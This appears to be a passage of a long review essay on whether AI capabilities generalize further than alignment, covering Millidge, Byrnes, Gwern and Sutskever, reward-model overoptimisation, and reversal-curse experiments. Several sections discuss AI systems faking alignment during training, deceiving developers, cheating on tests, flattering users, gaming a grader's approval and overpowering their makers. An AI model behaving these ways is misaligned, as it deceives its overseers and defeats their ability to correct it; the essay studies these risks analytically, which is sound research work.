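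A system might also be dangerous without becoming general in the way people are. Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was more confident than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He still assigned about a 20% probability to a group of scenarios in which these models transform the world or kill everyone.

### What today's models can support

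The weak conclusion is easier to defend. If models acquire their abilities piece by piece, high scores in chemistry and then in law aren't a sign that they have found a common core, and Soares can't cite these scores as the beginning of the leap he predicts. It is probably too strong to say that today's models give the thesis no support at all, since nobody trained Claude Fable 5 on the counterexample it found. But the counterexample is evidence only that capabilities generalize beyond training, and the thesis also claims that alignment generalizes less far.

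The weak conclusion does little to weaken Soares's case, which rests on people and evolution rather than language models. Barnett and colleagues object to this, arguing that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do and makes no testable predictions about earlier ones. Their objection is a good reason to put less trust in the thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

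*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that calling both present and future systems "AI" hides a large assumption that they work in similar ways, and that findings about language models need not carry over to future systems. Anyone who accepts this can't use either the good behaviour or the blind spots of today's models as evidence against the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

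The forum draft *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* notes that current models are friendlier than its author would have expected at their level of ability, and suggests this may be because they generalize poorly and need long training for each skill. A model that thought more coherently about itself and its situation might respond differently to the same alignment training, for example by pretending to go along with it. If so, poor generalization would be helping to prevent the problem Soares describes, and improving generalization would remove that protection. The draft reports no experiments, but it proposes giving the same alignment training to models that differ in how well they generalize and testing whether the better generalizers turn out less aligned.

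## The case that values transfer better than skills, or that both fail for one reason

The sceptics in the last section said a lot about skills but almost nothing about whether good behaviour carries over. Beren Millidge addressed that question in 2024. He argued that alignment generalizes further than capabilities because it will be easier for AI systems to learn to judge outcomes the way people do than to learn to bring those outcomes about. His argument uses "generalizes further" in only one of its possible senses, the one that compares judging with doing.

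Byrnes disagrees with Millidge, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he gives a good example of how values can extend further than skills. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People can also hold preferences about things nobody can do yet. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences could cover dangerous abilities before the AI acquires them.

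### Why judging might be easier than doing

Millidge begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model then scores the answers of the model they are training. Millidge points out that the reward model is often very small, sometimes a single layer on top of a large language model, and that developers have never put much effort into it. He also thinks that language models judge whether an act is ethical about as well as people do. People write about values all the time, so a model learns them with little extra training as it learns to predict text.

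He next argues that uncertainty is easier to handle when judging outcomes than when acting. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome would be good can assume that it would be bad, and will usually do fine. But an AI running a new factory has to try some things it is unsure of and guard against the right risks, or the factory will never produce anything.

Millidge also points to computer science results suggesting that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. He thinks values are similar, because people can easily tell whether an imagined situation would be good but find it much harder to make it happen.

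His other two arguments are about people. He says that most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and very few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. He also says that young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, well before they are good at getting it.

Millidge's evidence includes the uneven capability of AI models in 2024. Chatbots could already discuss ethics sensibly, while AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, often using tools) were struggling. Millidge took this as a sign that pursuing a goal coherently over a long period is fundamentally harder than learning about the world from text.

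Agents' progress has since weakened that evidence. In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. The following year, Claude Fable 5 helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Millidge was right that plausible moral judgments came before competent agents, but agents' successes since their failures in 2024 suggest that the lag between judgment and skills is shrinking.

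### Whether checking is easier for values too

Even in mathematics, checking isn't always much easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade the steps of their own solutions to hard, open-ended problems, and compared the results with human annotators' grades. All three graded steps correctly more often than they had produced correct ones. But *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that on two popular tests, models without a reference answer were almost as bad at checking answers as at producing them. They did much better only when they could choose from a list of answers.

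*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Some problems take less computation to check than to solve. In other cases recognition is easier than recall, as when someone can't remember a name but can pick it out of a list. Millidge's theoretical results concern computation. Judging whether a situation would be good seems closer to recognition, so the results don't obviously apply to it.

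Proofs are also unusual in having a fixed standard. Byrnes notes that a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a formal proof with complete confidence, but nothing comparable exists for moral philosophy or running a business. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that research on this subject compares producing a solution with checking it against a given standard. Writing the standard also requires producing something from scratch, and for human values, much of the difficulty lies in that step.

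Judging a plan also requires predicting its effects. One of Millidge's critics imagines an AI handing over a million lines of code and promising that the code will find a cure for cancer and do nothing bad. The cure would clearly be good, but it might be impossible to confirm that the code will do only that. A supporter of Millidge replied that managers check their workers' output, and that people can buy efficient air conditioners without much research. These checks work on familiar kinds of things, but the dispute is about unfamiliar ones.

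Byrnes gives an example against Millidge's claim that people rarely misjudge situations. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and Byrnes thinks the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs any benefit. The officials who fund it are getting what they want, so an AI that had learned to judge as they do would approve the funding too.

When someone pointed out that people disagree about whether a given president was great, the same supporter replied that the claim was only about mistakes by a person's own standards. This narrower claim is more plausible but less useful, because an aligned AI would have to judge the world by someone else's wishes, while a child who wants sweets judges it by their own.

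### From a good judge to a well-behaved system

A system can also judge well without caring about its own judgments. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that "[a]nswering questions about friendliness is not much evidence of friendliness." Byrnes thinks Millidge's argument assumes the AI is already robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful. He asks whether that motivation would survive once the AI had ideas and options that nobody considered during training.

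Millidge's partial answer is that developers use the reward model's scores to train the policy, so good judgments affect how the policy behaves even if it doesn't start out caring about them. But he says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values. He also concedes that a policy might find flaws in the reward model if developers let it optimize the scores without restraint, especially if the policy is much larger than the reward model.

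Even a weak bias in a reward model can cause trouble. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports that its reward model slightly preferred longer answers, with an average correlation of 0.06 between length and score. After training, the policy's answers were significantly longer than before. The researchers suspected that the reward model's bias was the cause and tried subtracting points for length. They could do this because length is easy to measure, unlike a quality such as sincerity.

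In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied the same problem in fiction. They trained models to write stories, using other models as judges, and rated the results with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. In one setting, 94% of the stories they examined opened with the same line, even though these stories came from the point in training that the larger judge rated highest. A judge that compares two stories at a time may be unable to detect that hundreds of others start the same way.

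The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a small reward model is enough. For a writer with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the most effective judge was the largest tested, with 14 billion. A judge's accuracy poorly predicted its usefulness in training. One partly trained judge agreed with the reference labels 79.2% of the time and produced a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Raychev and colleagues caution that none of this shows that judging is harder than writing, and their final ratings came from a model rather than people. Still, a judge that is accurate on ordinary examples, which make up most of Millidge's evidence, can do badly once another model is being trained to get high scores from it.

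Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that this reduced how much the policy exploited the reward model's flaws, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the exploitation never stopped entirely.

Treating uncertain outcomes as bad doesn't remove the problem either. It works only if the reward model's output reflects its uncertainty, and networks often make confident errors on unfamiliar cases, as Bhatia's did on nearly solved puzzles. Training also pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including cases it overrates.

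Millidge makes a good case that models will understand human values early, perhaps long before they can do much about them. But he doesn't show that a model that understands those values will act on them.

### One weakness behind both failures

Others think that skills and values fail to carry over for the same reason. Sutskever raised this possibility in his 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He suggested that one could say alignment is difficult because an AI's abilities to learn human values and to optimize for them are both fragile. He then asked, "Are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" He wondered what would happen if generalization were much better, but called such questions "still unanswerable."

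On this view, a coding model that reintroduces a bug it just fixed fails for the same reason as a chatbot that flatters a user who wanted the truth. Both have learned to match their training examples without learning what those examples were meant to teach.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) develops a similar idea in more detail in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern argues that neural networks are "smart in such stupid ways" because they memorize too well. A network can do well in training by storing a huge collection of facts and shortcuts, and training then does little to make it learn the rule behind them. People forget almost everything they read, and Gwern thinks this helps them find the rule. Gwern sees savants as the human version of a language model. One example is Kim Peek, who could memorize books as a small child but as an adult couldn't explain many common proverbs.

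The proposed remedy is to train a vast network, perhaps with 100 trillion parameters, on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The size of the adjustments made during training would repeatedly rise and fall. Large adjustments would knock the network out of memorized solutions, and smaller ones would let it settle, until it reached a solution that captured the general rule. Gwern calls this catapulting and compares it to grokking, the abrupt late jump from memorizing to generalizing.

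Gwern thinks that most improvements in capability do little for alignment because they are narrow or brittle, and alignment has to hold in situations far from today's, such as AI systems running a civilization. Real generalization would be an exception, because a catapulted network trained on a lot of writing about morality would have learned the values behind it, as a thoughtful adult has, so it would do the right things for the right reasons. Gwern presents this as a good starting point rather than a general solution to alignment, and gives the whole proposal a confidence rating of "unlikely".

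It runs into the same difficulty as Millidge's argument. A network that predicts moral writing perfectly has to predict villains' speeches as well as heroes'. That requires a great deal of knowledge about morality, but something else would have to give the network moral values.

Bad goals can also arise without bad generalization. The cleaning robot from the case for the thesis learned the goal of producing a clean picture, and it generalizes that goal flawlessly when it sweeps dirt under a rug in a new house. One could still call this a failure to generalize, because the robot didn't extend its training as its developers intended. But then "generalization" covers two abilities, applying what was learned to new situations and learning what the teacher meant, and improving one might not improve the other.

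The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* treats alignment as a problem of generalization. Networks usually generalize better when they train on more varied examples, so developers could also train them on decisions about whether to evade human control, or what to do given the chance to run the world. The post warns that this could backfire if it amounted to lying to a highly intelligent system.

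### If good behaviour depends on poor generalization

The draft *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* also links the two problems but draws the opposite conclusion, that poor generalization may keep today's models friendly. It notes that this friendliness has limits, since the models cheat on programming tests, flatter people and drop their friendly manner when someone finds the right trick. Another writer on the same network of forums makes the claim more firmly, arguing that current models are benign because they generalize badly. Predicting text isn't the reason, in this writer's view, because networks trained by reinforcement learning also generalize badly and are benign in the same way.

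The draft acknowledges that this is hard to reconcile with the plausible claim that a more general model should act more appropriately in new situations. Bushnaq's example of graders who prefer flattery in five answers out of a hundred suggests how both could be true. A model that generalizes poorly may flatter people only in cases much like those five. A model that generalizes better might conclude that sincerity is the rule and treat the five as noise, as Gwern would hope. Or it might infer that the real rule is to please the grader, which explains all hundred answers, and start flattering people wherever it expects them to like it.

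Which of these happens probably depends on the kind of mistake graders make. Gwern mentions evidence that networks can grok a rule even when some training labels are wrong. That is encouraging if graders make mistakes at random. But graders who like flattery make mistakes that follow a pattern, and a model better at finding patterns is more likely to learn it.

This would create a dilemma for people who try to make models resist manipulation. The draft suggests that resisting a broad range of tricks may take much the same ability as updating beliefs well in general, so a good defence could also make a model more capable. If current alignment methods work less well on models that generalize better, publishing such a defence might do harm. The companion draft *Can We Robustly Align AI Without (Dual-Use) Knowledge of Generalization?* argues that robustly aligning advanced AI requires understanding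 generalization, but that developing this understanding in public would be destabilizing. It leaves this conflict unresolved.

### What each view predicts

Suppose that models' blind spots gradually disappear, so that one which can refute a conjecture can also count patches of grassland.

If Millidge's argument is right, alignment will stay ahead of capabilities. Models already judge outcomes fairly well, so their skills should change more than their judgment. Their judgment should remain sound even about things they have only just learned to do.

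If Sutskever's suggestion is right, the generalization of skills and values should improve together. The models that cope best with reworded problems should also stay the most honest in unfamiliar settings, and a training method that fixes one weakness should help with the other. A new method that made models much more reliable at reasoning without improving their honesty would count against this view.

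The draft's worry is that alignment would fall behind because the same alignment training would work less well on models that generalized better. The draft suggests that the better generalizers in its proposed comparison could be models with extra training on code or step-by-step reasoning.

However, a model that generalizes better might also be better at pretending to be aligned. If it worked out that it was in training, it could behave well there and pursue other goals later. In an ordinary behavioural test, this would look the same as skills and alignment improving together. Good results would therefore fit Sutskever's suggestion and the draft's worry equally well, unless researchers could test models without the models knowing or examine their goals more directly.

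## The reply that the claim applies only above a threshold of generality

Sutskever's suggestion and the draft's worry are both about what happens as models come to generalize better. Soares and Yudkowsky would say that the asymmetry thesis is too, and that a model's failure to count patches of grassland is irrelevant to it. They claimed that skills carry further than good behaviour in systems whose capabilities have already begun to generalize far, not in every AI system, and a jagged model may not be such a system.

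Yudkowsky and Soares both included this condition when they made the claim in 2022. Yudkowsky wrote "once capabilities start to generalize far". Soares wrote "once capabilities start to generalize real well", and added in brackets that he predicts this will happen.

The threshold is much lower in the next item on MIRI's list, where capabilities generalize further than alignment "once they start to generalize at all". Bhatia's sliding-tile network would meet it, since it solved thousands of boards it wasn't trained on, and so would any modern language model. Yudkowsky probably didn't intend two different thresholds, because his example in that item is people walking on the Moon. But if "at all" is meant literally, the claim applies to today's models.

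People who think well of current models use the same reply. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models pretty well aligned. Hubinger would find it a close call to choose between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a median human would want, but is still very worried about future models. Even the optimistic essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next* says the biggest objection to its case is that AIs may not yet be smart enough to take over.

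### Where the threshold might lie

Soares describes the threshold as intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which people have and chimpanzees don't. An AI past it could master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. It probably wouldn't need training for its greatest feats, just as nobody had to breed generations of rocket engineers before the Moon landing. A system below the threshold might be superb at chemistry because its developers trained it in chemistry, but it would need more training for virology, which a system above the threshold would work out for itself. An AI wouldn't have to redesign its own mind to pass the threshold, since people can't redesign theirs and still far outdo other animals.

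The comparison with chimpanzees and the standard of danger set different thresholds. An ordinary person has whatever chimpanzees lack but can't threaten the world alone, so an AI might pass the first threshold without passing the second. An AI with uneven capabilities could still pass either one. For example, a system that had mastered bioengineering and persuasion would be dangerous even if it couldn't count regions in a picture.

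Steven Byrnes gives a more exact account in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, based on how a system learns. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning and thinks it has three ingredients: generating new ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating them, so that each round builds on the last without limit. Evolution does this with genes and scientists do it with theories. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, does it too, but only within chess, where the rules determine who has won.

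In most subjects no such rules exist, so selecting ideas is harder. Byrnes distinguishes judging ideas by outside evidence, such as an experiment, from judging them by one's own sense of whether they are plausible and coherent. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, while the mathematicians in the building use only their own judgment. People built modern mathematics this way, without software to check their proofs. Mathematicians' judgment also improves with practice, even without outside confirmation that they were right.

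Byrnes disagrees with Pope about how much outside evidence matters. Pope suggested that one of the few ways an AI could leap ahead would be to seek out useful new data, for instance by running biology experiments very quickly. Byrnes takes this to imply that people could measure how far an AI had got beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments and training runs, and he calls that complete nonsense. He argues that progress also depends on judgment, because someone has to work out which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. He points out that some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others.

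A cynic might reply that human judgment achieves little without evidence, since moral philosophy and economics have hardly advanced in fifty years. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it is far too strong. His threshold doesn't depend on whether the cynic is right, because a system could cross it using outside evidence, its own judgment or both. The question might matter more to people trying to detect when a system crosses the threshold, because experiments need laboratories and equipment, while a system that relied on its own judgment might need only computers.

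A model below this threshold may judge ideas well but can't keep building on its conclusions. Byrnes granted in January 2025 that chatbots could often tell whether an idea was plausible, and that reasoning models sometimes caught their own mistakes. But a model's correction lasted only as long as its current text, unless developers later trained it in. A person can permanently drop a belief they see is wrong, and scientists leave discarded theories out of later textbooks. Above the threshold, a group of AIs left alone for a month would learn more about any subject, as a group of mathematicians would about mathematics. Byrnes considers a system an AGI if it can figure out how to do things it doesn't know how to do, regardless of how much it already knows.

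He returned to this in March 2026 in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He doesn't think a model can pick up this kind of learning by imitating people. He left open whether language models could get it some other way, but then the learning would come from code that gathers data and retrains the model in a loop.

Bushnaq's argument that capable agents repair their own skills implies another threshold, because it covers only agents that can notice something is wrong despite their flaws. The agent that accepted its own path through a hedge was below that threshold. A model above it would see the line crossing the hedge, look for the cause and redo the route. A model may cross this threshold at different times in different domains. A broken program often produces an error message and a misread picture doesn't, so a jagged model could be well past the threshold in programming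 and far short of it in vision. Such a model could also correct a mistake with a logarithm today and repeat it tomorrow, in which case it would meet Bushnaq's condition but not Byrnes's.

### How a system leaves its training behind

Byrnes's account also explains why alignment might fail above the threshold. A system that learns autonomously causes its own distribution shift. Its discoveries give it options it never had in training, and some of those options lead to further discoveries, so it keeps moving away from its training distribution for as long as it runs. When a shift comes from outside, as when a hospital adopts a model that was tested in offices, developers can deal with it by testing the model in hospitals. They can't do the same for an autonomous learner, because nobody can list in advance the situations it will reach.

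Byrnes thinks a system's methods would still work after the world changed, because they don't depend on the subject. People used the scientific method for physics in the seventeenth century and use it for biotechnology now. But no experiment can show what a system's motives should attach to in the changed world. For example, people used to climb hills because they enjoy beautiful views, and some now get the same enjoyment from the video game Zelda. They still like views, but someone who wanted them to keep climbing could no longer rely on that.

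Something similar could happen to a research assistant that wants its supervisors' approval. It does excellent work as long as that is the only way to get approval. Then its research skill carries over to psychology, and it learns enough to predict exactly which reports will please them. Its good behaviour does not carry over, because it no longer needs to do excellent work to get approval.

This shows how an AI's motives could diverge from what developers wanted, but not that they will. An AI might use its inventiveness only on the task people gave it, and never to look for new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes thinks we can't count on this happening by default, but he doesn't think it's hopeless. One reader of his post, who was quite uncertain how well alignment would go, argued that human drives carry over badly to new situations because genes can specify only simple things, such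 as a liking for sweetness. The reader argued that a goal expressed as a concept, such as human flourishing, should hold up better. Byrnes had considered such plans and leans pessimistic about them, because the goal would have to survive an unlimited series of new ideas and options with nobody correcting it, and he knows of no precedent for that.

The outlook would be better if people stayed involved at every step, since they could say what they wanted in light of each discovery. Byrnes says people use current models in roughly this way, and he is happy about it. But this works because people still do the selecting and accumulating, and he doesn't expect that to last. If he is right, models' good behaviour under this arrangement is weak evidence about how models would behave without it.

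### Whether there would be warning signs

If AI systems approached the threshold gradually, developers might notice problems before systems crossed it. Another reader of Byrnes's post argued that progress would be gradual because it requires so much computing power, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the twentieth power of the desired accuracy. Doubling the accuracy would then take about a million times as much computing power. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the methods that align one will probably work on the next, and developers can fix problems as they find them. The reader acknowledged that AI systems improving AI without human involvement could undermine this argument.

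Byrnes replied that autonomous learning is unrelated to scale. Over 100,000 years, people went from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons with basically the same brains, and nobody gave them new training data. Language models had improved only because people kept supplying more layers, more data and better training methods. Smooth progress of that kind is a poor guide to when models will begin to improve the way people did, which Byrnes thought they had not yet done. The reader accepted the distinction but would still be surprised if the change came without warning.

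Byrnes doesn't think the change has to be sudden. He would bet that it will take longer than a single training run, and it might take a couple of years, though he expects people to squander that time. His reply therefore removes one reason to expect a warning, the smooth growth of capabilities, but it doesn't show that there would be no warning. During a two-year transition, some systems might accumulate a little knowledge on their own, and researchers could check whether the systems' motives drifted in the process.

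Yudkowsky argues that such checks might miss what matters. An AI doesn't face a real choice about overpowering its makers until it believes it would succeed, and he doubts that training it on a toy version of that choice would prepare it for the real one. Another problem he expects to appear late is an AI deceiving its developers in order to look aligned. If that problem appears at about the same point as the average alignment problem, around half of all alignment problems will first appear after it, when a system may already be hiding them. He also thinks a fast gain in capabilities could break many safeguards at once.

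Soares expects a sharp change because the one known case was sharp. People with machines abruptly overtook every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But this was abrupt only on the timescale of evolution. Nearly two centuries passed between the first balloon flights and the Moon landing, so an observer would have had plenty of time to notice the change.

### The claim with and without its condition

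The conditional thesis is that if a system's capabilities generalize far, they generalize further than its alignment. A counterexample would be a system that generalizes far and keeps its good behaviour. If jagged models don't generalize far, their failures can't refute the thesis, just as cars crossing a bridge can't refute an engineer who thinks it would collapse under a forty-tonne lorry. Those failures don't support the thesis either, so the case for it depends on Soares's arguments about evolution and the pull toward general competence. Evidence against those arguments still weakens that case, even if it comes from models below the threshold.

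Jaggedness is also relevant to Soares's forecast that AI capabilities will come to generalize this well. If models gain their skills by practising one task after another, as Reed argues, that may not happen for a long time. But developers have a strong reason to aim for such generalization. Yudkowsky points out that a system that can't generalize far from its training can't solve a problem like building nanotechnology, where learning from a million failed attempts isn't feasible.

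Bushnaq's 2026 post starts from the claim, with no threshold of generality, that a model that acts smart on its training data will usually stay fairly smart outside it unless its developers make a bad mistake, and that this will become truer as models improve. The claim covers today's models, so their failures count against it, as does the failure of Bhatia's network on nearly solved boards. But "usually" allows exceptions, and researchers who look for a weakness, as Zhang and colleagues did, can't show how common such weaknesses are. Measuring that would take a broad sample of unfamiliar tasks not chosen for their difficulty. If capable models did badly on most of them, the claim would be false. If newer models did no better than older ones, that would also count against the forecast of improvement.

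A defender of the asymmetry thesis can't switch between these versions to suit the evidence. Someone who cites the Jacobian counterexample to show that skills already carry over well can't dismiss the picture test by saying that no model has reached the threshold.

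## What the reversal curse shows about general ability

Suppose a language model is trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". If it is then asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, it will probably answer incorrectly. This failure, called the reversal curse, is a problem for the idea that training produces a general thinking skill, because the inference the model fails to make is so simple.

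A true sentence may not stay true if you swap its words. For example, "a spaniel is a dog" doesn't imply that a dog is a spaniel. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success by the inverse relation instead. If Plato taught Aristotle, then Aristotle was Plato's pupil, so a model that has learned the first fact should be able to answer "Plato" when asked who taught Aristotle.

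### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. To get facts that no model could have seen, they had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random. For one group of celebrities, the training sentences put the name first. For another, they put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each group had 30 facts, each paraphrased many times.

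Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and asked it questions in new wordings. When the question matched the order of the training sentence, the largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description, which is harder to match exactly, 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order, it gave the right name 0.0% of the time and the right description 0.1%.

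A model can give a wrong answer and still have learned something, so "The Reversal Curse" also tests whether a model given the description assigns the right name a higher probability than a random name from the training set. The paper reports tests on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs at each size, and no detectable difference in any of them. Training the smallest model on a larger set of 40,000 documents didn't help either.

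"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of requests about the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it could name the child for only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him when asked for her son. The gap is larger than the two percentages suggest, because the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent.

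This second test is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to identify private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why one direction doesn't teach the other

Write *n* for Daphne Barrington's name and *d* for her description. Training on "*n* is *d*" raises P(*d* | *n*), the probability of the description given the name. Bayes' rule connects this to the probability of the name given the description:

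P(*n* | *d*) = P(*d* | *n*) × P(*n*) / P(*d*)

In a hypothetical example, 30 celebrities are equally likely to come up, and before training the description has a probability of 0.001 after each of their names. Training raises that probability to 0.5 after Daphne Barrington's name and leaves it at 0.001 after the other 29. On hearing the description, someone with consistent beliefs would then raise the probability that it refers to her from one in thirty to 0.5 / (0.5 + 29 × 0.001), or about 95%.

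A next-token update doesn't necessarily have this effect. The loss on the sentence depends on the probability of each word given the words before it, so it includes the probability of the description given the name, but not of the name given the description. The update changes how the network predicts the description from the name. Predicting the name from the description is a different computation that starts from different words. Berglund and colleagues call the update myopic because it doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to make the reverse prediction.

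For any single sentence, the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule. One could identify Daphne Barrington by putting each of the 30 names in front of the description and picking the name that makes the description most probable. The inconsistency is between two sentences that express the same fact, "*n* is *d*" and "*d* is *n*".

In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) got answers from four open models with seven or eight billion parameters by reversing the question. The models rarely named one of the parent's actual children when completing a sentence such as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child is". So Seo and Lim took lists of 64 names, put each name into the sentence "[child]'s parent is", and chose the name that made the parent most probable. This picked a true child 87.9% of the time when the wrong names on the list were random. Scoring each name as a completion of the original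 sentence, corrected for how probable the name was regardless of the parent, picked a true child 73.4% of the time. The two methods would rank the names identically if both sentences drew on one coherent distribution over parents and children.

The better direction also depended on who was famous. In the facts above, the children were the ones with Wikipedia articles. In another set of facts, the parents were the famous ones, and sentences that began with the parent worked better. Seo and Lim suggest that text about a famous person usually makes that person the subject, so a model gets more practice starting from the famous name. This explanation isn't certain, because the two sets also differed in other ways, such as when the people lived.

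Another possibility is that models never properly learn that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out that most tests favour the word-order explanation without fully ruling this one out. It can't fully explain the reversal curse, though, because models handle inverse relations easily when the fact is in the prompt.

### Teaching both directions

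If order is the problem, one remedy is to train on both orders, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They used each text twice, once as written and once reversed, keeping names or short runs of words intact in the reversed copy. A sentence saying that Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer would also appear in a version that starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". In tests of a seven-billion-parameter model on the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy at supplying names from 0% to 99% and at supplying descriptions from 4% to 70%.

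The gains on real celebrities were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters this way, and its accuracy at naming a parent's famous child rose from 0.9% to 3.6%. That model was weak in the easy direction too, so the small gain may reflect its size more than the method. Another of their tests is harder to explain by size. Reverse training let models trained on invented biographies recover a person's name from the full set of details, but their accuracy stayed near zero when they were given only the date of birth.

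Ordinary training also failed when the data included clear examples of reversal. Golovneva and colleagues trained a model on pairs of made-up symbols, showing it every pair forwards and half of them backwards as well. A person would soon see that any pair can be reversed, but the model scored zero when tested backwards on the pairs it had seen only forwards.

Later remedies have had mixed results. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change to the fine-tuning data, called an identity bridge, raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversals. When Seo and Lim tried identity-bridge data on real parents and children with an eight-billion-parameter model, it named the right child 1.3% of the time. They also had a model fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, in any order,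 and it was right 1.8% of the time. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites other recent analyses which found that models built to fill in words in any order still have trouble with reversals.

Even when a remedy works, the model may not have learned a general ability to reverse facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide some words and have the model restore them. Ordinary training scored near zero on reversals, while the hidden-word methods scored 86.4% and 45.0% on the invented celebrities. When the researchers repeated the hidden-word training but never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0%. The models could answer a reversed question only if training had made them predict that kind of answer.

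Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at the networks' internal states. If both directions drew on one stored fact, the states for a fact and its reverse should be more alike than the states for two unrelated facts. They found little sign of this. A simple classifier couldn't tell the change in state between a fact and its reverse apart from the change between that fact and some other fact. This is consistent with the model storing a separate entry for each direction, as a phrasebook might list a word under English and again under French. The evidence comes from fairly small models, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it might have missed a more complicated link between the entries.

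*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the best evidence that the curse isn't a permanent limit. Wang and Sun trained ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on facts in which every person and relation was a single symbol instead of a name made of several words. The training data included some facts in both directions and others in only one, and the networks had to reverse the one-way facts. They did well without any special training method, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where always ranking the right answer first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5.

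So gradient descent can find the general rule. Wang and Sun suspect that names make it harder to learn, because a network forms one internal representation of a person when it reads the name and another when it is about to produce the name, and doesn't connect them. It would then have no single representation of Daphne Barrington to attach a fact to. They built a different kind of model that predicts these representations instead of words. It learned reversals from names too, but did worse as the networks got deeper and as more people shared part of a name.

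### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The same models can reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with a sentence about an invented celebrity and three worked examples, it gave the reversed answer nearly 100% of the time. Even the smallest version did this, although it completely failed to reverse facts it had learned by fine-tuning.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison more carefully in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts about invented celebrities, either by putting the whole training set in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on it. They then measured which of four names the model gave the highest probability to for a description. The model was right nearly every time with the facts in the prompt, but almost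 never after fine-tuning, which is much worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always gave higher probability to names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whether or not they fitted the description.

They also found that fine-tuning did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge, about which animals belong to which groups and what properties they have. The fine-tuned model reversed some of these facts, though it may have done so by association rather than logic. Having learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model could connect eagles with birds through the wings. Real knowledge is full of such connections, so tests on isolated facts probably exaggerate how badly models do in practice.

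Models can also often recognize an answer that they can't produce. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. One of their models, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, learned facts with the name first. It scored under 3% when it had to supply the name for a description, but 78% when it could choose from four names in the prompt. When the facts put the description first, the model scored 86% at supplying the name but only 31% at choosing from four options, where guessing would get 25%.

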